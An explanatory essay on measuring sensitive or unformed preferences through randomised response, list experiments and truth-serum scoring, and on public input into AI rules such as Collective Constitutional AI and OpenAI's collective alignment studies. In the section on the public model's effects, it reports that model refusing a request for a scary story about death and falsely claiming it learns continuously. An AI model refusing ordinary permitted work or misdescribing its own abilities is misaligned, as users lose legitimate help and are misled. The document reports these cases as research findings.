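Stanley Warner, in *Randomized Response*, published in 1965, suggested letting people answer with the help of chance. In one version of the method, each resident spins a spinner that nobody else can see. It points to "true" with probability 0.75 and to "false" otherwise, and the resident then gives a true or false answer accordingly. If π is the share of residents who really support the stop, the share who say "yes" is:

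λ = 0.75π + 0.25(1 − π), so π = (λ − 0.25) / 0.5

If 40% say "yes", the true share of supporters is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 30%. A neighbour who sees one resident's "yes" learns much less. If he previously thought there was a 30% chance that she was a supporter, he should raise it to 56%. If she had said "no", he should lower it to 12.5%.

The noise makes the estimate less precise. With n residents, its variance is 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.5² × n) = 0.96/n, whereas a direct question that everybody answered honestly would have a variance of 0.30 × 0.70 / n = 0.21/n. The city therefore needs to survey about 4.6 times as many residents for the same precision. Warner argues for accepting the noise because lies cause an error that doesn't shrink as the survey grows. Suppose a fifth of the supporters would deny their support if asked directly. The direct question would then show 24% support on average,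 however many people answered it. With 1,000 residents, its typical error is about 6 percentage points and the spinner's is about 3. With only 100 residents, the direct question is more accurate, with a typical error of about 7 points compared with the spinner's 10.

The calculation assumes that everyone obeys the spinner and has a view. Randomised response can uncover hidden preferences, but it can't distinguish them from random answers given by people who have no preference. People who answer at random say "yes" half the time, which the formula converts into 50% support. If a fifth of the street answered at random and everyone else opposed the stop, the city would estimate 10% support where there was none.

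### From survey answers to AI feedback

Computer scientists later gave this kind of protection a general definition, differential privacy. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies the definition to the comparisons used in RLHF. A procedure that scrambles each person's choice has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for every possible report:

P(report, given one true choice) ≤ e^ε × P(same report, given the other true choice)

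A smaller ε means more privacy. With Warner's spinner, a supporter says "yes" 75% of the time and an opponent 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The protection is called local because the scrambling happens before the report leaves the person. For example, a phone could flip some of its owner's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before sending them to the developer. According to *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025), randomised response reaches the theoretical limit for locally private comparisons, so a cleverer way of scrambling them would gain little.

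Warner could subtract the noise because he only wanted a percentage. When a developer trains a model on flipped comparisons, some of them push it in the wrong direction, and the errors don't cancel. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, found a way to make them cancel. They work with a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Each comparison nudges the model towards the reply the person chose. At a privacy loss of ln 3, a nudge of 0.4 would become 0.9 with probability 0.75 and −1.1 otherwise, so the average is still 0.4. They tested their version on a small Llama model at a privacy loss of 1. The trained model favoured the reply people had preferred in 64.9% of test comparisons, against 62.7% with simple flipping and 66.2% with no privacy.

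The loss of accuracy is small, but the protection is also narrower. The developer needs the real choices to calculate the nudges, so the method hides those choices from people who inspect the finished model but not from the developer. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) adds that hiding the choice is not enough if the text is also sensitive. For example, a resident who asks the city's assistant about her brother's release from prison has revealed private information in the question itself, before she rates the reply.

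People who give a lot of feedback are also harder to protect. If a resident answers ten questions about the same opinion, her privacy losses add up, and the limit on the ratio rises from 3 to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Keeping the total at ln 3 would require a spinner that points to "true" only about 53% of the time. Measuring an evenly divided opinion would then take more than 300 times as many people as asking directly, instead of four times. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) warns that randomised response loses much of its usefulness when each person gives many answers, as paid labellers normally do.

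Privacy methods differ in whose answers they protect. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) trained models to predict answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics and gender. Randomised response gave the lowest error at most levels of privacy. However, they applied the noise to a group's combined answer to each question, such as its median, and not to each person's answer. At a privacy loss of 9, they would expect the noise to change fewer than one of the 1,500 training labels, so good accuracy at that level shows very little about how much privacy protection increases error.

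### Hiding an answer in a count

In a list experiment, a city randomly divides residents into two groups and asks each person how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. One group's list might have three statements, "I own a bicycle", "I have taken a night bus this year" and "I have complained to the city about noise". The other group's list adds "I support a bus stop beside the hostel". If the first group's average is 1.5 and the second's is 1.8, about 30% of residents support the stop.

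A resident who says "four" reveals that all four statements are true of them, while one who says "two" reveals almost nothing about which ones are. Researchers therefore choose statements that are unlikely all to be true of the same person. The method also assumes that the extra statement doesn't change how people count the others.

Its precision is poor because the city must estimate a small difference between two noisy averages. Suppose 1,000 residents take part and the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1. The margin of error on the 30% estimate is about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

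### What happened when researchers could check

To test these methods, researchers need a sensitive fact that they can learn in some other way. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (2015), used the result of a secret ballot, Mississippi's 2011 vote on an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll taken a day earlier found 44% of likely voters opposed, but 57.6% voted against it. Many people were apparently unwilling to tell an interviewer they would vote "no".

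Rosenfeld and colleagues took a sample of 2,655 people from the official record of who had voted, in 19 counties where opposition had been unexpectedly strong, and interviewed them by telephone. For the randomised response, people tossed a coin and said "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted "yes". The averages of the raw answers imply these results:

| Method | Estimated "no" vote | Gave no answer |
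|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 40% | 19% |
| List experiment | 44% | about 2% |
| Randomised response | 63% | 13% |
| Official result | 65% | |

The list experiment barely improved on the direct question, while randomised response gave estimates close to the truth. A fourth method did well but was less precise. Researchers asked people's opinion of the governor, reminding only some of them that he had campaigned for the amendment, and inferred opposition from how far the reminder lowered his rating.

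The success of randomised response is a little puzzling because the design exposed the embarrassing answer. Anyone who said "no" must have tossed tails and voted "no". The estimate may therefore have been accurate for a reason other than privacy, possibly because some confused people said "no" by mistake. In a practice round, people were told to say "yes" if they tossed heads or had voted at all. Everyone in the sample had voted, yet about 8% said "no". Each percentage point of such mistakes in the main question would raise the estimated "no" vote by two points. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that counties with more mistakes in the practice round did not have higher estimates, which counts against this explanation. The survey's response rate was only about 5%, so those who took part may have differed from other voters.

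*More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018), a study that could check individuals' answers, came to a less favourable conclusion. The researchers recruited 6,505 people online to play dice games in which they could win two dollars by lying about the result. In one game, the researchers recorded every roll, so they knew who had cheated. In the other, they could calculate the proportion of cheats from probability. They then asked the players whether they had been honest, either directly or with one of three forms of randomised response.

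Two of the three forms did no better than the direct question. The third, the crosswise model, asks people only whether their answers to two questions are the same. One question is sensitive and the other is harmless, such as whether their mother was born in January or February. The crosswise model estimated that about 15% of players cheated, compared with 5% or less from the other methods. It got more cheats to confess, but it also counted a fair number of honest players as cheats. Random answers push its estimate towards 50%, just as they do with Warner's spinner. Without the dice records, the higher estimate would have looked like a success if one assumed that more confessions mean a more accurate estimate. Wolter and Diekmann raise the same concern about list experiments in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*.

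The two studies may disagree partly because of the setting. The Mississippi voters were talking to a stranger, whereas the dice players were filling in an anonymous form for pay. The dice players had less reason to be embarrassed and perhaps less patience with instructions. A well-rehearsed form of randomised response might be worthwhile if the city sends interviewers to the street with the hostel, but a plain question is probably better if it uses an anonymous online form.

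### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

These techniques remove a reason to lie but don't give people a reason to tell the truth. The payments considered earlier, such as the Clarke tax, do so through the decision that people's reports affect. Dražen Prelec, in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), proposed rewarding the answer itself. Each person answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer it. For choosing answer k, a person scores:

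ln(share of people who gave answer k / average predicted share for k)

An answer earns a positive score if it is surprisingly common, meaning that more people gave it than the group predicted, based on the geometric mean of their predictions. A second score rewards accurate predictions and is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. If half the street supports the stop, a resident who predicted 43% support gets about −0.01 on this second score, and one who predicted 24% gets about −0.15.

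The first score rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose a street may be friendly to the hostel, with 50% support for the stop, or unfriendly, with 10%, and residents consider the two equally likely before they consult their own views. A supporter should then conclude that the street is probably friendly and predict 43% support. An opponent should predict 24%. If everyone else is honest, the scores are:

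| Answer | Score if friendly | Score if unfriendly | Supporter's expected score | Opponent's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | +0.43 | −0.95 | +0.20 | −0.45 |
| "No" | −0.27 | +0.20 | −0.19 | +0.03 |

Both do best by telling the truth, even though the city doesn't know their true opinions. The argument requires a large group whose members start with the same beliefs about the street and draw the same conclusions from the same opinion. They must also care about the score and expect others to be honest. A supporter who is sure she is the only one has no reason to expect "yes" to be surprisingly common.

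In practice, researchers usually just tell people that honest answers score higher. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec did this in a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about dubious research practices. They told some participants that the size of a donation to a charity of their choice would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by the scoring rule. In that group, 35% admitted reporting an unexpected finding as though they had predicted it, compared with 27% of the others. For falsifying data, the figures were 1.7% and 0.6%. The increases are plausible, but treating them as a sign of greater honesty relies on the same assumption that misled researchers about the crosswise model. The announcement might also have worked without any scoring rule behind it.

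In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the city infers a forecast from each person's answer instead of asking for one. It then pays each person according to how well that forecast fits a randomly chosen neighbour's answer. In the example, the city would treat a "yes" as a forecast of 43% support and a "no" as a forecast of 24%. A supporter who expects her neighbours to be honest does best by saying "yes", because she expects 43% support. To set the forecasts, however, the city must already know how opinions on such streets tend to vary.

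A more serious problem is that the street's residents can earn more by agreeing to all give the same answer, so the scheme would pay them to keep hiding the views the city wants to learn. If the forecasts are scored by their logarithm, an honest supporter expects a score of −0.68 and an honest opponent −0.55. If everyone says "no" regardless of their views, each resident gets −0.28, and nobody gains by being the only one to say "yes".

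Xi Alice Gao and colleagues tested peer prediction in *Trick or Treat* (2014), in which groups of online players repeatedly saw private clues and reported them. Many groups learned to coordinate on uninformative reports. When the researchers paid players without peer prediction, most told the truth consistently. Later schemes reward agreement on the same question but deduct for agreement across different questions, so always giving the same answer earns nothing. Both kinds of scheme still need to link payments to individual answers, which is what the woman who supports the hostel stop fears, so they suit careless or self-interested people better than frightened ones.

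Rewarding people for matching a pattern in others' answers may encourage those who have no view yet to look for that pattern instead of thinking about what they want.

### Answers that change within a fortnight

Researchers can't check a preference that someone has not formed against an official count, but they can at least see whether people give the same answer twice. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order of presentation varying. On controversial cases, they changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, though the rate varied widely between people. Changes were more common when people took longer to answer and found the decision difficult.

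Most surveys ask each person once, so an AI system trained on the answers treats that day's view as settled. If people are asked again and their answers change, the meaning of the change depends on its pattern. Someone who finds two patients almost equally deserving will go back and forth between them. Someone who is still forming a view should switch and then keep the new answer. Someone who answers carelessly will change answers even in easy cases. Researchers can look for these patterns over ten sessions, but with two they can only count the changes.

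Instability causes particular trouble for active learning, in which a computer uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question. Suppose the city wants to know how many minutes of waiting a resident would accept to save a minute of walking. If each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities, ten questions can identify one value out of 1,024. But if each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only about 35% of the time, and after an early error this simple procedure never returns to the half that contained the correct value.

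Vijay Keswani and colleagues tested active learning on simulated people in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024). When preferences drifted, answers were noisy or the model of people's judgments had the wrong form, active learning sometimes did no better than asking questions at random, and sometimes worse. It remained useful when the instability was small and the model roughly matched how people judged.

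An experiment with real people was more encouraging. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, used a method that allows for some inconsistency in people's answers. They showed 193 people pairs of policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients should get scarce critical care beds. Each person answered ten questions chosen by the method and ten chosen at random, with unrelated puzzles in between. The computer used each set of answers to recommend one of 25 policies, and the person then chose between the two recommendations. Ninety-four people preferred the recommendation based on the method's questions, 61 preferred the one based on random questions, and 38 were indifferent.

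The final choice is a good test of whether the method predicted what people wanted at the end of the session, but not of whether they had wanted it at the start. Half of the participants saw the chosen questions first and half saw the random ones first, and Johnston and colleagues found no sign that the order mattered. This is some evidence that the questions did not shape people's preferences, but everyone had answered both sets before the final choice. A stronger test would give each person only one set and compare the two groups a week later.

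### Discovering a preference or accepting a description

Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021) looked for this change directly in *Participatory Algorithmic Management*. They asked 25 shift workers how important features of a work schedule were to them, such as total hours and having the same days each week. Then, as in the food charity study, a computer inferred weights from their choices in pairwise comparisons, about 28 per worker on average. One worker initially valued total hours and a regular number of days. After seeing the inferred weights, she agreed that working only on weekdays mattered most to her and that total hours ranked near the bottom.

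On average, weekday work gained weight and consistent schedules lost it. Firm preferences hardly moved. Many workers gave total hours about the same weight before and after, presumably because they already knew how much money they needed. This is roughly what one would expect if the comparisons helped people work out what they wanted on matters they had not yet thought about.

The models' accuracy makes that interpretation less certain. They predicted 84% of workers' choices about which colleague should get a shift, but only 56% of their choices about their own schedules, which is barely better than chance. Yet 15 of the 25 workers preferred the inferred schedule weights to the ones they had stated, and the researchers noticed that workers paid more attention to the weights than to the models' accuracy. Some may have accepted a partly random description of their preferences and then found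 reasons for it.

People often accept an incorrect description of their views. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed some of the statements on a moral survey after people had filled it in. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one of two reversed statements as their own view. Researchers could adapt this method to test elicitation tools by showing workers the weights inferred for a stranger. If workers accepted those as readily as the weights inferred for them, their agreement would show only that the description was plausible.

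Developers can watch what people do instead of asking them, but a purely theoretical analysis suggests that this can shape behaviour as much as a leading question can. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models an algorithm that maximises the time people spend on it. In the model, a person decides deliberately whether to start on something, but impulse determines how long she continues. Suppose she wants calm music while she works, but a favourite singer holds her attention for thirty minutes at a time and calm music for ten. For calm music to keep her listening longer on average, she must refuse the singer more than two thirds of the time, even when she would enjoy it. Only people who look far enough ahead find this worthwhile, and the rest end up with whatever maximises their time on the algorithm. Shirali shows that even a small signal that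 takes some effort, such as an extra click to register disapproval, makes it much easier for people to steer the algorithm.

### Interviews by language models

With a fixed set of comparisons, researchers can't ask people to clarify their answers. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas let a language model choose and word the questions. It might ask a resident whether he minds walking and, if he says he minds only in the rain, ask about shelters. Participants spent up to five minutes with the model on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. A model then used the conversation to predict their judgements on new cases.

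The predictions were often better than those based on instructions that participants wrote or examples that they labelled. Participants also found the conversation less effort, and some said it raised considerations they hadn't thought of. Raising new considerations may help people with unformed preferences, but it also makes the accuracy harder to interpret. If the model brings up rain and the resident then judges new cases partly by whether it is raining, the model may have helped create the preference it predicted.

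Language models can change the opinions people express. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. An interviewer that only asks questions is presumably less persuasive than an assistant that suggests sentences, but its questions still determine what people think about.

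### The moral graph

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman designed a method that allows for some change of mind. In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), they asked a representative sample of 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to three divisive requests. One came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion.

A language model first interviewed each participant about the reasons behind their answer and tried to get past slogans to what they would pay attention to when making such a choice. It then wrote the result on a card for them to approve. Someone who began by saying the chatbot should oppose abortion might end up with a card about helping the girl notice which of her convictions are really her own, or about finding older people she trusts.

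Participants then saw pairs of values, each with a short story about a person who had switched from acting on one value to acting on the other. They judged whether that person had become wiser. When enough people said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. These arrows form a network called the moral graph. A developer can use it to find the values that people consider wisest in a given situation, instead of counting how many people support each answer. For example, two residents who disagree about crime warnings might both accept that helping a person get home safely is wiser than merely avoiding blame.

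Afterwards, 89% of participants felt that the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not judged their own value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, including women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although these participants were given no extra weight. This is consistent with people being able to recognise insight in the values of others.

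Approval is weaker evidence that the cards were accurate. A language model writes fluently, and someone may approve a card because its view appeals to her more than her own, much as people defended the reversed answers on the moral survey. The stories also present one value as an earlier stage of another. Participants can say that the person in a story did not become wiser, but someone who thinks the two values are permanently opposed may find that no story describes the disagreement fairly. A critic could reasonably say that the method measures which changes of mind people admire rather than what they want.

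To measure how much an interviewer influences residents' preferences, the city could randomly assign residents to two interviewers that emphasise different things, perhaps safety and cost. Suppose 60% of the first group and 45% of the second then prefer a short walk to a frequent bus. Random assignment made the groups alike beforehand, so apart from chance, the interviewers caused the 15-point difference. If the difference disappears when the city asks again a month later, the interviews had only a temporary effect. If both groups reach the same view and keep it, the preference probably depends little on the differences between the interviewers. It could still depend on what they have in common, especially if both use the same language model, so it would help to include a third group that gets only the timetable and time to think.

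Some of an interview's influence is welcome. A resident who learns that the frequent bus comes every five minutes has good reason to change his mind, and he would probably agree if he saw how the interview had affected him. To check this, the city could show each resident what the other interviewer emphasised and ask whether he still stands by his answer.

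## What happened when the public was asked to write rules for AI models?

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that experiments with public decision-making, asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believe it produced the first language model trained on principles that came from the public as a group. If people's say in the rules justifies imposing them, it matters how much of the final text came from those people.

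### A constitution from a thousand Americans

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region, but couldn't also match them by race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and had discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted a lot of junk responses. The filter probably tilted the sample towards people with a particular interest in AI. The researchers assumed it would do little harm because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, but many people who have heard of ChatGPT never talk about it.

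Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements of their own. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start with. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. Together they cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that this kind of training couldn't meet, such as having the AI report crimes.

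Participants didn't talk face to face, and they couldn't reply to one another or ask what a statement meant, so the process was closer to a poll whose respondents write the questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that letting people deliberate might produce a more reflective result.

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers had Polis sort participants into groups that voted alike. It found two. They then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group would agree with it, which they call group-aware consensus:

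GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose group A contains three quarters of the participants and group B the rest. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. A statement with 95% support in group A and 60% in group B also has about 86% support overall, but scores only 0.57. The researchers' cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would get in. This scoring rule protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also makes the result depend on how many groups the software finds. A statement with 86% support in each of four groups would score only 0.55. A bloc large enough to form its own group could also veto any statement by rejecting it.

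The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, because they wanted the two texts to be comparable and thought a similar length would make training more likely to work. They then merged statements with much the same meaning and reworded each as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles.

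Two of the researchers' own examples were left out because the groups disagreed about them. One said the AI should put the collective or common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other said it should put personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare. But a principle about encouraging "the common good between humans" was included. Participants could agree on the common good as long as nobody had to give anything up for it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to settle conflicts between principles, and those conflicts are where a designer most needs the public's help.

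About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it shouldn't. The public's constitution had no close match for Anthropic's principles about content suitable for children or about not posing as a medical authority.

Some of the overlap between the two constitutions may come from the 21 example statements that were on the site from the beginning. The researchers had adapted seven of them from Anthropic's constitution, and at least five of those seven reappear in the public's constitution, including one against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty. Huang and colleagues doubt that the examples changed much, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. Participants also had to vote for the examples,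 and most people do oppose torture. But participants didn't have to think of these statements themselves.

### What the new rules changed

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own, keeping everything else the same. The models scored about the same on a broad test of knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test that measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on it.

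People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. The models' harm ratings differed by 22 Elo points, which means one model would win about 53% of comparisons. The difference was only just statistically significant, and it is unclear which model it favours, because Huang and colleagues call the score harmlessness in their text and harmfulness in their table.

A cross-section of Americans wrote the public model's constitution, but the model's answers to political survey questions were two to three percentage points less similar to the opinions of every political group than the other model's were. The researchers think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. The lower similarity need not be a failure, since people may want a chatbot to be impartial without wanting it to share their views.

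Some rules had effects that the voters might not have expected. One principle favoured the response that was "least scary", and when a researcher asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused to write one. Another favoured responses that indicate learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied that it was designed to learn continuously, while the other model correctly replied that it didn't learn from new experiences. The researchers chose these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often these effects occur. Participants voted on the principles without seeing examples of how a model might apply them, though Huang and colleagues say they could have provided some. The researchers also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

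*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) cites the experiment as showing that constitutions written by the public can match or exceed developers' own in legitimacy, but the experiment didn't measure legitimacy. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a better supported claim, citing the public model's equal or better performance to conclude that a more participatory kind of alignment is possible. Even so, a company could have added the same lines about impartiality and disability without asking anyone. The case for asking the public depends on whether the company would have thought of those lines itself, or on people's right to be asked.

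### OpenAI asks people to judge replies

Also in 2023, OpenAI gave grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic input. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* notes that the programme funded ten teams across twelve countries. One team developed the moral graph, in which people judged whether moving from one value to another made someone wiser. The grants paid for research into methods, and OpenAI did not promise to adopt any rule that participants chose.

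OpenAI then ran its own studies. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) described pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and *Collective alignment* (August 2025) gave a fuller account. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They all had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

Participants looked at between 5 and 20 invented requests on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible replies to each, and gave their reasons. OpenAI had generated three of the replies to cover a range of realistic opinions and added a fourth from GPT-4o, one of its models. A more recent model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, which participants had not read, and OpenAI compared the two sets of rankings.

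People agreed about 80% of the time with the rankings one model made from its reading of OpenAI's Model Spec. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. If so, some of the agreement may reflect what the model had learned about people's preferences rather than whether people would approve of the Spec itself.

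OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted amendments and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed. For example, people would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent. But OpenAI expects the researcher-led method to become impractical as the number of participants grows.

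OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, one change it adopted replaced wording that allowed "general" persuasive political content with wording that allows such content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the party, politician or topic. The ban on exploiting particular people's characteristics to manipulate them remained. OpenAI rejected a proposal to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences, which many participants had favoured, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults, which a large share of participants had supported, until it had better safeguards.

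These refusals are defensible. Someone ranking four replies to one request isn't thinking about what happens when a political campaign sends a million such requests, and OpenAI says that participants judged replies without weighing such trade-offs. But this is a reason to ask people a better question, and OpenAI instead decided for them. It also didn't check with participants that the final proposals matched what they meant.

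Participants could also write their own criteria for a good reply. OpenAI explained in a follow-up that it did not show these to anyone else, so only the person who wrote a criterion rated it, and there was no way to tell how many others agreed. On Polis, by contrast, one participant's idea could win the support of hundreds of others.

### Objectives from the public, rules from experts

The "least scary" principle went wrong because people approved a rule without knowing what it would do. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this by asking the public only about objectives and letting experts work out which rules would achieve them. For example, someone without medical training who is judging replies to a person in a health crisis may want that person to survive, yet prefer a reply that would make things worse. Her choice combines a value that nearly everyone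 shares with a mistaken prediction about what the reply would do.

The test of the method covered three kinds of conversation about mental health, from requests for information to high-risk cases. About 300 members of the US public first discussed what they wanted on a platform called Remesh, and GPT-4 turned the statements with the broadest support into draft objectives. Seven mental health experts revised the drafts in a two-hour workshop. Another group of about 300 people then voted on them. An objective passed if more than 75% of voters supported it overall and more than 66% supported it in every segment of the population, defined by characteristics such as age, religion and political party.

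The final sets of objectives had between 96% and 98% support, and at least 92% in every segment. An earlier process that asked the public to approve a whole policy on mental health had reached 76% support. Konya and colleagues suspect the difference arises because people who disagree about what works can still agree on what they want. Objectives may also get more support because they are less specific than policies. Nearly everyone wants a chatbot to keep a suicidal person safe and to respect that person's privacy, but a rule has to specify when the chatbot should urge that person to tell somebody.

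The experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of conversation. For each rule and each objective, they judged whether following the rule would help, hurt or make no difference. A rule's weight is the share of experts who said it would help minus the share who said it would hurt, averaged over the objectives. To score a reply, GPT-4o rates how well it follows each rule, from −1 for breaking it to 1 for following it, and the method takes the weighted average:

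score = Σ (rating × weight) / Σ weight

If a reply follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2, it scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. The scores correlated closely (0.84) with experts' own assessments of 65 replies. A reply the experts considered good scored higher than one they considered bad about 96% of the time.

This is good evidence that the rules capture what the experts think. It is less certain that they capture what the public wants, because the public never saw the rules or rated the replies. The average weight was only 0.35, so for a typical rule and objective, many experts expected no benefit or even harm. Some of the experts' disagreement about a rule may be about values, such as how much risk justifies interrupting a private conversation. The method assumes that the public settled such questions when it approved the objectives.

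### Whose ratings train the model

Most people who influence a model's behaviour do so by rating replies rather than writing principles, and developers choose the raters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how much that choice matters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five replies to prompts about gender. The raters used five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. People gave different ratings to the same reply in about 85% of cases.

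Some of the differences were between demographic and political groups. Men rated the replies as less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than white participants did. The researchers then trained separate versions of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings produced replies that scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by about 5 points, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by a similar amount.

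What the researchers did with the ratings had larger effects. All the methods below lowered toxicity compared with an untrained model:

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | 0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Used one rater's answer | 0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Reducing the five-point scale to two points cut the effect from 0.242 to 0.198. So a company that recruits a perfectly representative panel could still lose much of what its members said if it takes a majority vote on each reply. The result in the last row may be partly due to a shortage of data, since people agreed on only about 15% of the replies.

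Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives makes models safer, but their evidence shows only that it makes them less toxic as scored by GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's ratings matched those of human experts 85% of the time, but they reflect a single standard of toxicity, and the study had already shown that people's standards differ. If men and women disagree about whether a reply is toxic, a lower score can't show which of them is right.

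*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes choosing raters by lot, with quotas to match the population, instead of using whoever signs up. The paper describes this as still falling short of democratic legitimacy, because demographic quotas are an imperfect stand-in for people's values. In the study by Ali and colleagues, agreement about toxicity was fairly low even among raters of the same sex, ethnicity or political leaning, which supports this caution.

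### Who writes the rules now

Anthropic's 2023 constitution borrowed from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and rules that DeepMind had written for a chatbot called Sparrow. According to *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), the main author of the current one is Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, who drew on the experience of researchers who work with Claude. Beltoft and colleagues find the change troubling because the constitution's justification now rests on its own arguments instead of on sources that already have some public standing. The older text was hardly more democratic, though, since unelected lawyers wrote Apple's terms. Outsiders can also dispute a published argument more easily than an unexplained choice of sources.

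Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) report in *Democratic AI is Possible* that Anthropic used one of the public's principles from the 2023 experiment in training a model it released. The principle concerned people with disabilities.

Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text to the Model Spec. OpenAI says that many changes since the first version came from public feedback, including its collective alignment work. The document separates hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, from defaults, which users and developers can change. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals about rules with more authority. The public therefore has the most influence over rules that individual users can already change themselves.

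No public process binds either company's document. Ovadya and colleagues offer a way to describe such arrangements more precisely. Their Democracy Levels, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, record how much power an organisation has handed over for a given kind of decision:

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the organisation decides alone | The drafting of Anthropic's current constitution |
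| 1 | Informs the organisation, which interprets the results as it likes | *Collective Constitutional AI*; OpenAI's 2025 survey; Meta's Community Forums |
| 2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless the organisation vetoes it by a procedure set in advance | None of these cases |
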